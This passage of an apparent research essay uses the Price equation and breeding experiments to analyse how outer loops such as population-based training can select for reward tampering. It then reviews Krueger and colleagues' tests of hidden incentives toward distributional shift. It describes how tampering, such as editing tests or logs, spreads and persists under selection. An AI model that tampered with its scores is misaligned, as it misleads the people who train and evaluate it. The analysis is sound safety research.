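| M_B f_B | Selection between groups | The outer loop copies learners with high measured scores |
| M_g f_g | Selection within a group | The inner loop follows the gradient of its own objective |
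| b_B, b_g | Change without selection, such as mutation | Perturbed settings, momentum, forgetting |

If tampering neither raises nor lowers an inner loop's objective, the term M_g f_g adds no tampering, except where training toward something else happens to change the same weights. The term M_B f_B does not change, because it depends only on the outer score and on how the learners differ. Frank's formula applies to any number on which a loop selects, including a flawed measured score.

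An inner loop that is indifferent to tampering also doesn't counteract an outer loop that favors it. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) proves that natural selection raises average group fitness by the full genetic variance in group fitness only if there is no selection within groups. Gardner concludes that groups will look designed to maximize their own fitness only where something, such as genetic identity among the members, almost eliminates competition within them. An indifferent inner loop creates a similar situation for tampering because it pushes learners neither toward tampering nor away from it.

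### Three conditions for outer selection

The covariance is zero if the learners do not differ or if fitness has no slope on the trait. The trait must also survive copying. An outer loop therefore selects for tampering only if

1. the candidates differ in how much they tamper,
2. whatever the outer loop copies reproduces the tampering, and
3. tampering raises the score on which the outer loop selects.

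These are versions of the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. The *Evolutionary Pressures* section of an AI safety textbook applies Lewontin's conditions to AI development as a whole. AI systems vary, later generations retain some of their traits through learning or direct copying, and people copy the systems that seem more useful.

Each condition can fail separately. Fully trained Q-learners may not differ from one another, a learner with fresh weights may not repeat what the last winner did, and tampering with the reward function does not raise a learner's score if the outer loop uses a stored copy that learners cannot access.

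The third condition also depends on the copying rule. Suppose the outer loop overwrites the bottom 20% of learners with copies of the top 20%. An exploit that lifts a learner from the middle of the ranking to the 70th percentile gives it no extra copies, but one that lifts a learner out of the bottom 20% keeps it from being overwritten.

Selection can also eliminate the variation it depends on. Once every learner tampers, the covariance is zero, so a developer who measured it only at the end of a run would find no sign of selection.

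### How fast tampering spreads when weights are copied

When population-based training (PBT) overwrites the bottom 20% of learners with random picks from the top 20%, the top learners leave two copies on average. For simplicity, suppose they leave exactly two, the middle 60% leave one, and the bottom 20% leave none. Suppose also that 5% of learners tamper, that tamperers always rank first, and that inner training doesn't change this behavior.

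| Outer step | Tamperers before | Copies per tamperer | Tamperers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 1.33 | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | 1.25 | 100% |

The tamperers' share of the population doubles at each outer step until they fill the top 20%. After that, it grows by 20 percentage points per step, because only a fifth of the population can leave an extra copy each time. At the intervals that Jaderberg and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, six outer steps would take 6 million to 60 million training steps.

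Random copying makes the early spread of tampering less regular. If one learner in twenty tampers, each of the four overwritten learners has a one in four chance of copying it, and the chance that none does is 32%. This only delays the spread, because the tampering learner ranks first and the outer loop never overwrites the learner in first place. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which each learner compares itself with a random other and copies it if the other scored higher. Under that rule, a rare trait that always wins also almost doubles at each step, from 5% to 9.75% and then to 18.5%.

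Now suppose that inner training removes the behavior from a fraction u of its carriers during each interval. While tamperers are rare, their share is multiplied by 2(1 − u) at each outer step. It grows only if 2(1 − u) is greater than 1, which means that u must be below one half. If u is below one half but above zero, the share settles at a level where copying and unlearning balance:

| Carriers that unlearn per interval (u) | Long-run share of tamperers |
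|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 40% | 30% |
| More than 50% | 0% |

These figures follow from the copying rule. When between 20% and 80% of learners tamper, their share p becomes (p + 0.2)(1 − u) at the next comparison, which is stable at p = 0.2(1 − u)/u. If unlearning is slightly too weak to eliminate tampering, about a fifth of the population therefore continues to tamper.

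The threshold is lower if tampering is less reliable. A tamperer that reaches the top 20% only half the time, and otherwise lands in the middle, leaves 1.5 copies on average, so its behavior spreads when rare only if u is below one third.

A longer interval gives training more time to remove the behavior. If training removes it at a steady rate, u is below one half only if the behavior's half-life under training is longer than the interval. For example, with a half-life of five million steps and an interval of one million, 13% of carriers unlearn the behavior per interval, and it settles at 87% of the population. With an interval of ten million steps, 75% unlearn it and it dies out.

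Active unlearning, such as MONA achieved with camera blocking, can therefore stop the spread. A learner that is indifferent to a behavior may forget it by accident while learning other things, but nothing in its objective makes it forget the behavior faster than the outer loop copies it.

### When the outer loop copies only settings

Because hyperparameter search normally starts each run from fresh weights, the link between parent and offspring is weaker. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses a form of the Price equation that separates this link out:

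change in average z = Cov(w, z′) + E(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the average trait of the offspring. In a hyperparameter search, that is the rate at which fresh runs with the same settings tamper. If a run tampered by chance rather than because of its settings, then w and z′ do not vary together, and selection produces no response, however much the tampering raised the winner's score.

Settings often have some influence, and the breeder's equation, R = h²S, covers these intermediate cases. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* lists it among the results that follow from Price's equation. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average trait. The heritability h² is the slope of the offspring's trait on the parents' trait. S is how far the selected parents' average trait exceeds the population's, which is Cov(w, z) in the terms used here. The equation assumes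 that parents and offspring would have the same average trait without selection, and that a parent's fitness is linked to its offspring's trait only through the parent's own trait.

In three hypothetical outer loops, 5% of runs tamper at first, and each tampering run counts twice in the next round. The rest of the score does not depend on the settings.

| What the outer loop copies | Heritability | Tampering in the next round |
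|---|---|---|
| Weights, faithfully | 1 | 10% |
| Settings, where one in eighteen leads to tampering in 90% of runs and the others never do | 0.89 | 9.5% |
| Settings, where half lead to tampering in 8% of runs and half in 2% | 0.02 | 5.1% |

The middle row might describe a search over the optimization horizon, where a long horizon makes an exploit worth learning. Copying settings then spreads tampering almost as fast as copying weights does. In the last row, tampering is mostly due to chance, and the response is about fifty times smaller. Selection there also can't raise tampering above 8% of runs, the rate in a population made up entirely of the worse settings.

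Frank distinguishes the two kinds of outer loop by whether inner learning is heritable. When it is, the outer loop passes on a learner in its trained state. In one of Frank's examples, the outer loop replaces a weaker agent with a clone of a strong one, as PBT does. Frank says this combines the broad exploration of a population with the efficiency of gradient-based learning inside each agent.

With nonheritable learning, the outer loop passes on the learner's starting point but discards what it learned. This favors starting points from which learning goes well. In one system Frank describes, networks inherited their starting weights, their learning rate and the way they calculated performance. Each network then trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of rounds. Its final performance determined how much it contributed to the next generation, but the trained weights did not carry over.

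An inner loop can guide outer selection even when its search is random and its results are not inherited. Frank simplifies a model by Hinton and Nowlan in which each individual inherits a string of 20 bits. Only one target string counts as success, and all others score equally badly, so a random string has about a one in a million chance of success. Each individual changes its bits at random for several rounds and succeeds if it reaches the target at any point, but it passes on only the string it inherited. Individuals that start near the target reach it more often, so selection moves the inherited strings toward it over the generations.

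The random changes in this model correspond to an inner loop that does not optimize for the target. Similarly, a search that copies only settings or starting weights could move toward those from which learners easily find an exploit by chance, even if the learners' training doesn't reward finding one.

PBT copies weights, but with a long enough interval it behaves like a search over settings. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, model a version of PBT in which the chance of being copied is proportional to exp(F), where F is the outer score. If inner training is very fast compared with outer selection, the weights settle into a distribution that depends only on the settings h and not on the weights that the learner inherited. From then on only the settings evolve, and their effective fitness is

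F̄(h) = log of the average of exp(F) over the weights that training with h produces

An exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. For example, one setting might always score 1, while another scores 0 in 95% of cases and uses an exploit to score 5 in the rest. The second setting averages only 0.25, but its effective fitness is about 2.1, compared with 1 for the first, so the population shifts toward the second. The exact formula applies only to this copying rule, but Borghi and colleagues argue that the reduction to settings alone holds for other rules too.

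Real training may never reach this limit. Jaderberg and colleagues ran PBT on a set of three-dimensional game environments and copied only the weights, leaving the settings unchanged. This still outperformed random search, though copying both weights and settings worked best. If training had erased what the learners inherited, copying weights could not have helped. An exploit that does not affect the inner objective is probably slow to fade, because only noise and side effects of training would remove it.

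### Two senses of group selection

Biologists use "multilevel selection" in two senses. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, explain the difference by what changes in frequency:

- In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), an individual trait becomes more or less common, and groups matter as the surroundings that affect each individual's fitness.
- In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a type of group becomes more or less common, so the groups themselves must differ in how they reproduce, persist or die out.

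The two senses can require counting different things. Gardner repeats an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which two groups each produce twelve offspring. One group's offspring form four groups of three, and the other's form three groups of four. The two groups are equally fit if fitness is the number of individual offspring, but the first is fitter if fitness is the number of offspring groups.

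Most outer loops in machine learning fit the second sense, with the learner in the place of the group.

| Outer loop | What reproduces | Sense that fits |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | Whole learners, with weights and settings | MLS2 |
| Hyperparameter search | Settings, from which new learners grow | MLS2 with weaker inheritance |
| Reward search | Reward functions, with edits | MLS2 with weaker inheritance |
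| Program search without training | Programs, with edits | Ordinary selection at one level |
| Choosing one trained model to release | A whole model, once | MLS2 for a single round |
| Selection among learners that share an evaluation | Individual learners | MLS1 |
| Meta-gradients | Nothing; one learning rule changes by gradient | Neither |

Under MLS2, a learner's fitness is the number of copies the outer loop makes of it, which need not be an average of anything inside the learner. So a training log in which tampering never earned any inner reward is no evidence against the outer loop favoring tampering.

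MLS1 applies when learners affect each other's scores. Suppose each team of learners shares a results log, and one learner spends part of its time corrupting its team's log so that the whole team scores higher. That learner falls behind its teammates, who get the same benefit without the work, but its team does better than the others. Altruism in biology has the same structure. In the simulations of *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, selection within colonies tended to work against altruists, so selection among colonies had to favor them for altruism to evolve. Tampering on behalf of a team would likewise spread only if the advantage between teams outweighed the loss within them.

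Gardner argues that the distinction disappears if one measures the success of any unit by its expected long-term genetic contribution, since counting by individuals and counting by groups then give the same answer. Martins and Nomura acknowledge such doubts but still find the distinction useful for clarifying what is changing and how an author assigns fitness. In a nested search, the distinction is a reminder to specify what the outer loop copies before calculating anything.

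### Identity, cause and correlation

The Price equation is true by definition, so it yields no predictions by itself. The forecasts for PBT above came from the added assumptions that tamperers always rank first and that copies keep the behavior. Critics have compared the equation to a footballer's answer that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that someone learning the game needs exactly this information, and that a general definition of selection is useful in the same way.

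In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Frank derives the Price equation from the rule for the change in a product and notes that such a decomposition only describes the change. It supports a causal claim only with a further assumption about what would have happened if one factor had changed and the others had stayed the same.

Even an exact decomposition can contain misleading numbers. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, simulated a population in which fitness rose with the square of a trait and the trait's linear effect was zero. The usual linear form of the Price equation still held exactly, but its coefficient for the linear effect was 0.984. Van Veelen considers it a warning sign when a coefficient changes with the makeup of the population. This happens in the PBT example, where the slope of fitness on tampering is 1.05 when 5% of learners tamper,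 1.25 at 20% and 0.83 at 40%, although neither the exploit nor the copying rule changes. A slope measured in one round is therefore a poor basis for predicting later rounds.

A trait can also spread without helping its carriers. Gardner describes a neutral or mildly harmful gene that happens to be common among individuals who are thriving for other reasons. Copying a learner's weights passes on everything that it does, so the same can happen in PBT. Suppose that four of twenty learners have a much better learning rate than the rest, and that one of these four tampers in a way that slightly *lowers* its score. With the copying rule from before:

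1. All four rank at the top and leave two copies each. The share of tamperers doubles from 5% to 10%, exactly as it did when tampering paid.
2. Over the next three steps, honest learners with the good learning rate take over the places of learners with the bad one. The tamperers hold on at 10%.
3. At the fifth step everybody has the good learning rate, the tamperers rank last, and the outer loop overwrites them.

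The covariance at the first step is the same whether tampering helps or hurts. For such cases, Gardner proposes calculating the covariance separately within each class of comparable individuals. Here, each class contains learners with the same learning rate, and the covariance among them is negative by the second step. A more direct test is to undo the tampering and score every learner again. If the ranking stays the same, the winning learner did not win because of tampering.

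### Disagreement about the level of selection

Biologists measure how much selection acts on groups in two main ways, which can disagree. One splits selection into Cov(W, Z) and the average covariance within groups. The other is contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth proposed in 1987. It regresses each individual's fitness on the individual's own trait and its group's average trait, and counts as group selection only what the individual's own trait cannot explain.

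Suppose that ten learners train with a long horizon and ten with a short one, and that eight of the long-horizon learners and two of the short-horizon learners tamper. Whatever their horizon, tamperers leave 1.5 copies on average and the others leave 0.5. The covariance between tampering and fitness is 0.25, which Price's method divides into 0.09 between the two horizons and 0.16 within them. More than a third of the selection thus appears to act on the horizon. In contextual analysis, a learner's own tampering accounts for all of its fitness, so there is no selection at the group level. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating, uses contextual analysis because Price's method may count a by-product of selection on individuals as selection on groups.

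The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose the developer reserves ten places for each horizon in every round, and within each horizon a tamperer leaves three times as many copies as an honest learner. Both groups then have the same average fitness, so Price's method finds no selection between them. But a tamperer leaves about 2.1 copies in the short-horizon group, where few of its rivals tamper, and only about 1.2 in the other group. Contextual analysis counts this difference as a group effect.

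Gardner objects that contextual analysis studies how groups affect the fitness of individuals, so the individual remains the unit of selection and the method does not capture group selection in the traditional sense. Okasha argues that contextual analysis sometimes represents the causes better. Martins and Nomura conclude that the disagreement cannot be settled by algebra, because the correct interpretation depends on the process that produced the numbers.

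In the example without reserved places, that process is known, and contextual analysis is the better guide to what a developer should do. A learner that doesn't tamper gains nothing from a long horizon. Repairing the score would remove every tamperer's advantage, and with it the apparent advantage of the long horizon. The two short-horizon tamperers could still spread if the developer only banned the long horizon.

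## Breeding experiments with selection at two levels

A breeder who measures yield and chooses which animals reproduce is running an outer loop. The animals in each cage also compete with one another, so selection acts at a lower level too. A breeding program can fail because this competition favors individuals that contribute little to the yield, or because selecting for the measured yield favors a trait the breeder does not want. The second failure can occur even if selection within cages is neutral, so it is the closer parallel to an outer loop around indifferent agents.

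### Egg counts and aggressive hens

Hens that share a cage affect one another's laying. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs a year than average but causes each of its eight cage mates to lay five fewer. A breeder who counts eggs per hen will keep this hen, although its cage produces 20 fewer eggs.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, selected whole cages rather than individual hens. The program began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed each sire family (hens with the same father) together and kept or rejected it as a unit. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of such experiments, gives the cage size as nine birds.

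| Yearly result | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. Average survival doubled, while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third. Most of the change in survival occurred by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens, which lived alone and so had no cage mates to injure them. Because of this difference in housing, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of selection from changes in conditions between years, but those changes would have had to be very large to explain the result.

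A popular account of this work, in the introduction to Prosocial World's interview with Muir, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), adds a line bred from the best layer in each cage, which supposedly became so violent that only three of nine hens survived. Muir's paper does not describe this line. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper with the same main title, compared the behavior of the group-selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain.

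Muir explains in the interview that commercial breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg, so they tested hens in single cages and made little progress. A hen that lives alone has no other hens to attack, so the breeders' score left out aggression, which mattered once hens shared a cage.

A later experiment with Japanese quail, reported in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, compared two selection rules side by side. The experimenters restricted feeding, so the birds had to compete. They selected one line on each bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and the other on a total that also included its effect on its group mates. Over 23 rounds of selection, the line selected on the total gained 0.52 grams per hatch (± 0.25). The line selected on own effects gained no weight, and its deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch (± 0.15). In that line,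 the birds' genetic effects on their own weight had improved, but their effects on one another had worsened and canceled the gain.

A whole group's score still depends on who the animals' neighbors are. Muir recounts that a pig-breeding company improved its animals' welfare very quickly through group selection, but that later owners dropped the line because its pigs lost fights with pigs from other lines.

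### Population size in flour beetles

Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles were among the first to test social effects by selecting groups. Wade formed groups at random, selected some for large population size and others for small, and used beetles from the chosen groups to continue each line. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, group selection worked for both large and small population size, but selection on individual beetles did not. Goodnight later found the same contrast for leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant.

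A general improvement in laboratory conditions would not explain the downward result, because it would have raised numbers in both lines. The result also means that selection produced populations with fewer beetles simply because the experimenter gave them higher scores.

In doctoral research described to Prosocial World, Muir worked with the same kind of beetle and selected individuals that could survive in a group on very little food. They evolved to grow faster, turn into pupae first and then eat the slower pupae. They met the criterion of survival at the expense of the rest of the group.

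### Microbes that stop producing

In a microbial community, selection among cells can start to reduce the community's yield within a single round. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* (Xie, Yuan and Shou, 2019) models 100 communities of two species. A Helper digests farm waste and releases a by-product that a Manufacturer needs to grow. The Manufacturer spends a fraction f of its potential growth on a useful product, so it grows at only (1 − f) times its full rate. Cells inherit f, with occasional mutations. Each community starts with about 100 cells and doubles about six times. The experimenter then measures each community's total product, picks the best communities and splits them into new ones.

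Total product is highest when f, the fraction of its potential growth that a cell gives up to make product, is 0.41. But a mutant that makes no product outgrows its neighbors. In the time the mutant doubles six times, a cell with an f of 0.41 doubles about 3.5 times, so the ratio of non-producers to producers grows more than fivefold in one round. When Xie and colleagues picked communities at random, non-producers took over and the product fell to zero.

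Picking the communities with the most product prevented this collapse but barely raised production, because much of what made a community win was not heritable. An experimenter who tries to pipette 100 cells may transfer anywhere from 70 to 130, and communities that started with more cells, or with a larger share of Helpers, made more product. In one round, the winner had a below-median average f and won because of a lucky start.

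When Xie and colleagues simulated a cell sorter that gave each new community a fixed starting mix, production rose nearly to its maximum. Breeding from the top 10% of communities, instead of only the top one or two, helped somewhat because unlucky communities could still be chosen. Waiting until the food had almost run out also helped somewhat because slow starters could catch up.

Selection among communities can hold back a trait that the lower level favors. In another version of the model, Helpers could evolve to grow fast enough to crowd out Manufacturers. When selection among communities was effective, the Helpers' growth rate stayed far below its possible maximum. An outer loop can therefore maintain a trait even when the inner loop works against it.

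*The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, a meta-analysis, covers 13 laboratory experiments. Eight had positive effects, but the average effect was not significantly different from zero, and a sample this small could easily miss a real effect. Several studies also lacked a proper control, such as lines in which the experimenter picks communities at random. Controls matter because a community's trait sometimes improves without any selection, as Xie and colleagues note.

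In an early experiment, Swenson and colleagues compared starting communities that differed a hundredfold in size. They expected the smaller ones to vary more and so respond better to selection, but the smaller ones did not respond better. Xie and colleagues suggest that much of the extra variation was not heritable. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental successes so far as modest. It proposes a method, tested in simulation, that has communities of known species compete repeatedly and regularly reshuffles which species are combined.

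### A yield that drives its producer extinct

Xie and colleagues also considered scoring communities by the amount of product per unit of Manufacturer biomass. This score is roughly proportional to f/(1 − f), which keeps rising as f approaches 1. At an f of 0.7, the score is more than three times as high as at 0.41, but the Manufacturers grow too slowly to keep up with the Helpers and eventually die out. Selecting on this score therefore pushes f up and can eliminate the species that makes the product.

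Cells with a higher f grow more slowly, so selection among the cells opposes every step of this process. In this model, an outer loop with a flawed score can therefore produce the unwanted trait even when the inner loop selects against it.

How an experimenter sets up the next round can create a similar problem. If each new community receives a fixed fraction of its parent instead of a fixed amount of biomass, large communities produce large offspring, which make more product because they start with more cells. Xie and colleagues found that selection under this rule favors ever larger starting communities instead of a higher f.

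### A gene that biases its own inheritance

House mice provide a natural case in which the lower level gains without improving anything at the level above. The *t* haplotype is a block of linked genes that occupies about a third of one chromosome. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. However, as Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) explain in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, the haplotype acts as both a poison and an antidote, and impairs the tails of only those sperm that lack it. Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured the effect in laboratory-born descendants of wild mice:

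| Father | Mother | Living pups that inherited *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Non-carrier | 89.7% of 175 |
| Non-carrier | Carrier | 51.8% of 203 |
| Carrier | Carrier | 78.6% of 109 |

Ordinary inheritance would give 50% in the first two rows. In the wild population, 24 of 28 pups of carrier fathers and non-carrier mothers inherited *t*. Embryos with two copies of *t* die before birth, and litters with two carrier parents were about 40% smaller.

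When *t* is rare, few embryos inherit two copies and die. Carrier fathers pass it to about 90% of their pups and carrier mothers to about half, so if carriers breed as well as other mice, their share of the population grows about 1.4-fold per generation. As carriers become common, more embryos inherit two copies and die. With 90% transmission through males, a standard model predicts that two thirds of mice will carry *t*. Yet *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a review of such genes, reports that the share of carriers ranges from 0% to about 30% across populations.

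Multiple mating may explain some of the gap. Because *t* disables a carrier male's sperm that lack it, he has only about 56% as many working sperm as a non-carrier, which is a disadvantage if the female mates with both. In Manser and colleagues' model, having fewer sperm reduces the share of carriers by only about 20%, even if every female mates with two males. The reduction is larger if the carriers' remaining sperm also compete poorly. Manser and colleagues followed a barn population in which *t* declined over 5.5 years, and their simulations show that multiple mating could account for the decline. Selection on whole animals still has not eliminated *t*, which has probably existed for 1.5 to 2 million years.

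### What carries over to machine learning

Selection among groups works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, migration is rare and failed groups leave no survivors, according to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*. Most biologists consider these conditions unlikely to occur together in nature. Population-based training (PBT) comes close to them by design, because it keeps nothing of a learner that it overwrites.

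Engineers also know exactly what they copy, whereas breeders have to estimate heritability from offspring. PBT copies weights exactly, so it avoids much of the random variation that stalled selection in Xie and colleagues' communities. A hyperparameter search that starts each run from fresh weights is more like seeding those communities by pipette, because each new initialization adds random variation.

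Muir's program took 14 years to produce published results for generation 6, while PBT can complete six rounds of selection in a single training run. Engineers may therefore have less time to notice an unwanted trait, but they can repeat the process with a different score, or with random copying as a control.

Cheating by the lower level carries over less well to machine learning. Hens, cells and *t*-bearing sperm gain by leaving more descendants than their neighbors, but the weights inside a learner do not reproduce separately. Free riding like that seen in microbes would require several learners that share a score. Selecting for a poorly chosen yield can do harm without any cheating, so the quail and the product-per-biomass score are closer models of an outer loop around indifferent agents.

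None of the animals or microbes in these experiments could tamper with the measurements. An aggressive hen can make its rivals lay fewer eggs, but it can't falsify the breeder's count of them. The *t* haplotype comes closer to tampering because it changes how inheritance works, but a learner could do something similar only if it had access to the code or files that the outer loop uses for copying. Some learning agents can edit their own tests or logs, so an outer loop could select exploits that no breeder has had to guard against.

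## Controlled experiments with learning agents inside an outer loop

A programmer, unlike a breeder, can remove one level of selection and leave everything else unchanged. Krueger and colleagues trained simple learners with and without an outer loop to see whether the outer loop alone would reveal an incentive that ordinary training hides. An earlier workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, raised the same concern and tested it in one simple environment. The later paper uses two, which it calls unit tests. In each, a learner can improve its score either in the intended way or by changing the data it will meet later. A training method fails the test if its learners improve their scores by changing the data.

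### A prediction test

The first test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, both of which average zero. A hidden state s, which is either 0 or 1, controls how much y₁ varies:

y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

next s = 0 if the prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise

N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both numbers. But predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ makes the next y₁ exactly zero, and therefore perfectly predictable. Summed over both numbers, the expected loss per step is σ² + 1 for a learner that always predicts zero and about 1.25 for one that keeps its second prediction just above 0.5. The second learner does better in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25.

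The inner loop is gradient descent on the two predictions. It uses only the current error, so on average it pulls a raised second prediction back toward zero. Training therefore works against the exploit, which makes the test harder for the outer loop than it would be if training were neutral. Population-based training (PBT) tunes the learning rate and ranks learners by their loss on the last step of each interval.

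Learners trained with gradient descent alone passed the test, but those trained with population-based training (PBT) and a large population often failed it. PBT could preserve a raised prediction by copying it, and perhaps also by selecting learning rates so low that training hardly changes it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the second test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

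| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

At every step, defecting raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that cooperates with probability p therefore earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step, which ranges from −½ if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

"Cooperation" is the unwanted behavior here. It stands for any action that gives up immediate reward to make the learner's future data more favorable, such as a recommender narrowing its future audience. A myopic agent should defect, so a training method fails if its learners cooperate more often than they defect.

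The inner loop is REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Its discount factor is zero, and the policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. As in the first test, PBT tunes the learning rate and ranks learners by their reward on the last step of the interval.

REINFORCE alone almost never produced cooperation. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. As they had expected, the learners cooperated when the population was large enough and the interval between PBT's comparisons was short enough. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. Short intervals give PBT more chances to act and leave the inner loop less time to train cooperation away.

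The amount that cooperation costs at the current step is adjustable. Krueger and colleagues write the reward as

R = (1 if the learner cooperated last time) + β · (1 if it cooperates now) − ½

with β = −½ in the main experiments. At β = 0 cooperation is free, and the inner learner is truly indifferent to it. They used that setting as a baseline and put the weight of their argument on the harder one, where the outer loop has to overcome the inner loop's training.

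### Why an interval of one is enough

PBT also produced cooperation when it compared learners after every step. At that interval, the outer loop uses only a single reward, just as the inner loop does, so the result doesn't fit the natural explanation for the failures, which is that the outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon than the inner loop.

Krueger and colleagues point to a correlation between how a learner acts now and the state it starts from. Copying replaces a learner's weights but does not reset its environment, so the last action still affects the next reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it tends to start from the better state.

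Suppose half of a large population cooperates on 90% of steps and the other half on 10%. Their rewards at any one step are then distributed as follows.

| Last action, current action | Reward | Frequent cooperators | Frequent defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | ½ | 9% | 9% |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 81% | 1% |
| Defect, defect | −½ | 1% | 81% |
| Defect, cooperate | −1 | 9% | 9% |

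The top 20% of the population consists of the 9% that earned ½ and some of those that earned 0. About 77% of this group are frequent cooperators, and about 77% of the bottom 20% are frequent defectors. One round of copying therefore raises the share of frequent cooperators from 50% to about 61%. Cooperating at the scored step lowered a learner's own score by ½, but the frequent cooperators ranked higher because of what they had done one step earlier.

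Krueger and colleagues also work through an example with five agents, no inner loop and an interval of one. All five cooperate until one, A1, switches to defecting. They conclude that the two defectors that result keep copying each other in a repeating cycle. The payoffs give a different ending, in which PBT overwrites the lowest scorer with the highest at each step:

| Step | A1 | A2 | A3, A4 and A5 | Copying |
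|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 replaces A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | A2 replaces A1, with no effect |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A3 replaces A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A3 replaces A1, with no effect |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | A3 replaces A2 |

After the fifth step, all five agents cooperate again. A defector gains only when the agent that last used its environment cooperated. So the example gives stronger support than the cycle would for the paper's broader claim that PBT can sustain cooperation at an interval of one.

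In the reverse case, a single cooperator among four defectors earns −1 at its first step and ranks last, so PBT removes it before it benefits from its investment. With an interval of two, it would earn 0 at the scored step while the defectors earned −½, and PBT would copy it. An interval of one can therefore preserve cooperation among agents with fixed choices but can't start it from a single cooperator. In the actual experiments, the learners began with varied, random policies, so PBT had different policies to select from.

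### Two control algorithms

To separate the longer horizon from the correlation, Krueger and colleagues tested two algorithms that each have only one of these features.

For the longer horizon, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one. This is consistent with the payoffs, since from a given starting state, an agent that cooperates for T steps earns T/2 − 1 more than one that always defects, which is a loss of ½ at T = 1 and a gain of 4 at T = 10. The result also means that a gradient-based outer loop can reveal the same incentive as evolutionary copying.

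For the correlation, they used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. The agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average, but 10% of the time it picks at random. If both states were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that mostly cooperates is usually in the better state. When it happens to defect, it earns ½, which raises the average for defecting, so it defects again. Its next defections earn −½ each, so the average falls and it goes back to cooperating.

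In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages close to −0.07. In the others it learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps, but it depended on the experimenters starting the agent in the better state with one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½. Without this start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a zero discount factor does not by itself make a learner behave myopically, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem would arise by accident.

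### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel and moves each one to a different copy of the environment at every step, in a fixed rotation. A learner that cooperates improves the state of its environment, but the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to an environment before the next comparison. Under PBT, learners compete for rank, so a learner that cooperates not only loses the reward for doing so but also helps a rival.

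Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and with it, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. The exception was PBT with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Chance may be partly responsible, since PBT overwrites two of the ten learners at every step and a lucky policy can spread quickly in such a small group.

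The method requires copies of the environment that do not affect one another and that stay similar enough for a learner to move between them. In the third experiment, the copies did not stay similar enough.

### The recommender simulation

In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news site, a reader arrives at each step, and more loyal types of reader arrive more often. A small neural network predicts what the reader will click and fills the top position accordingly. The recommendation then changes the reader's type in two ways:

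loyalty of the type increases by 0.03 × its interest in the top article

interest of the type in the top article increases by 0.003, after which its interests are rescaled

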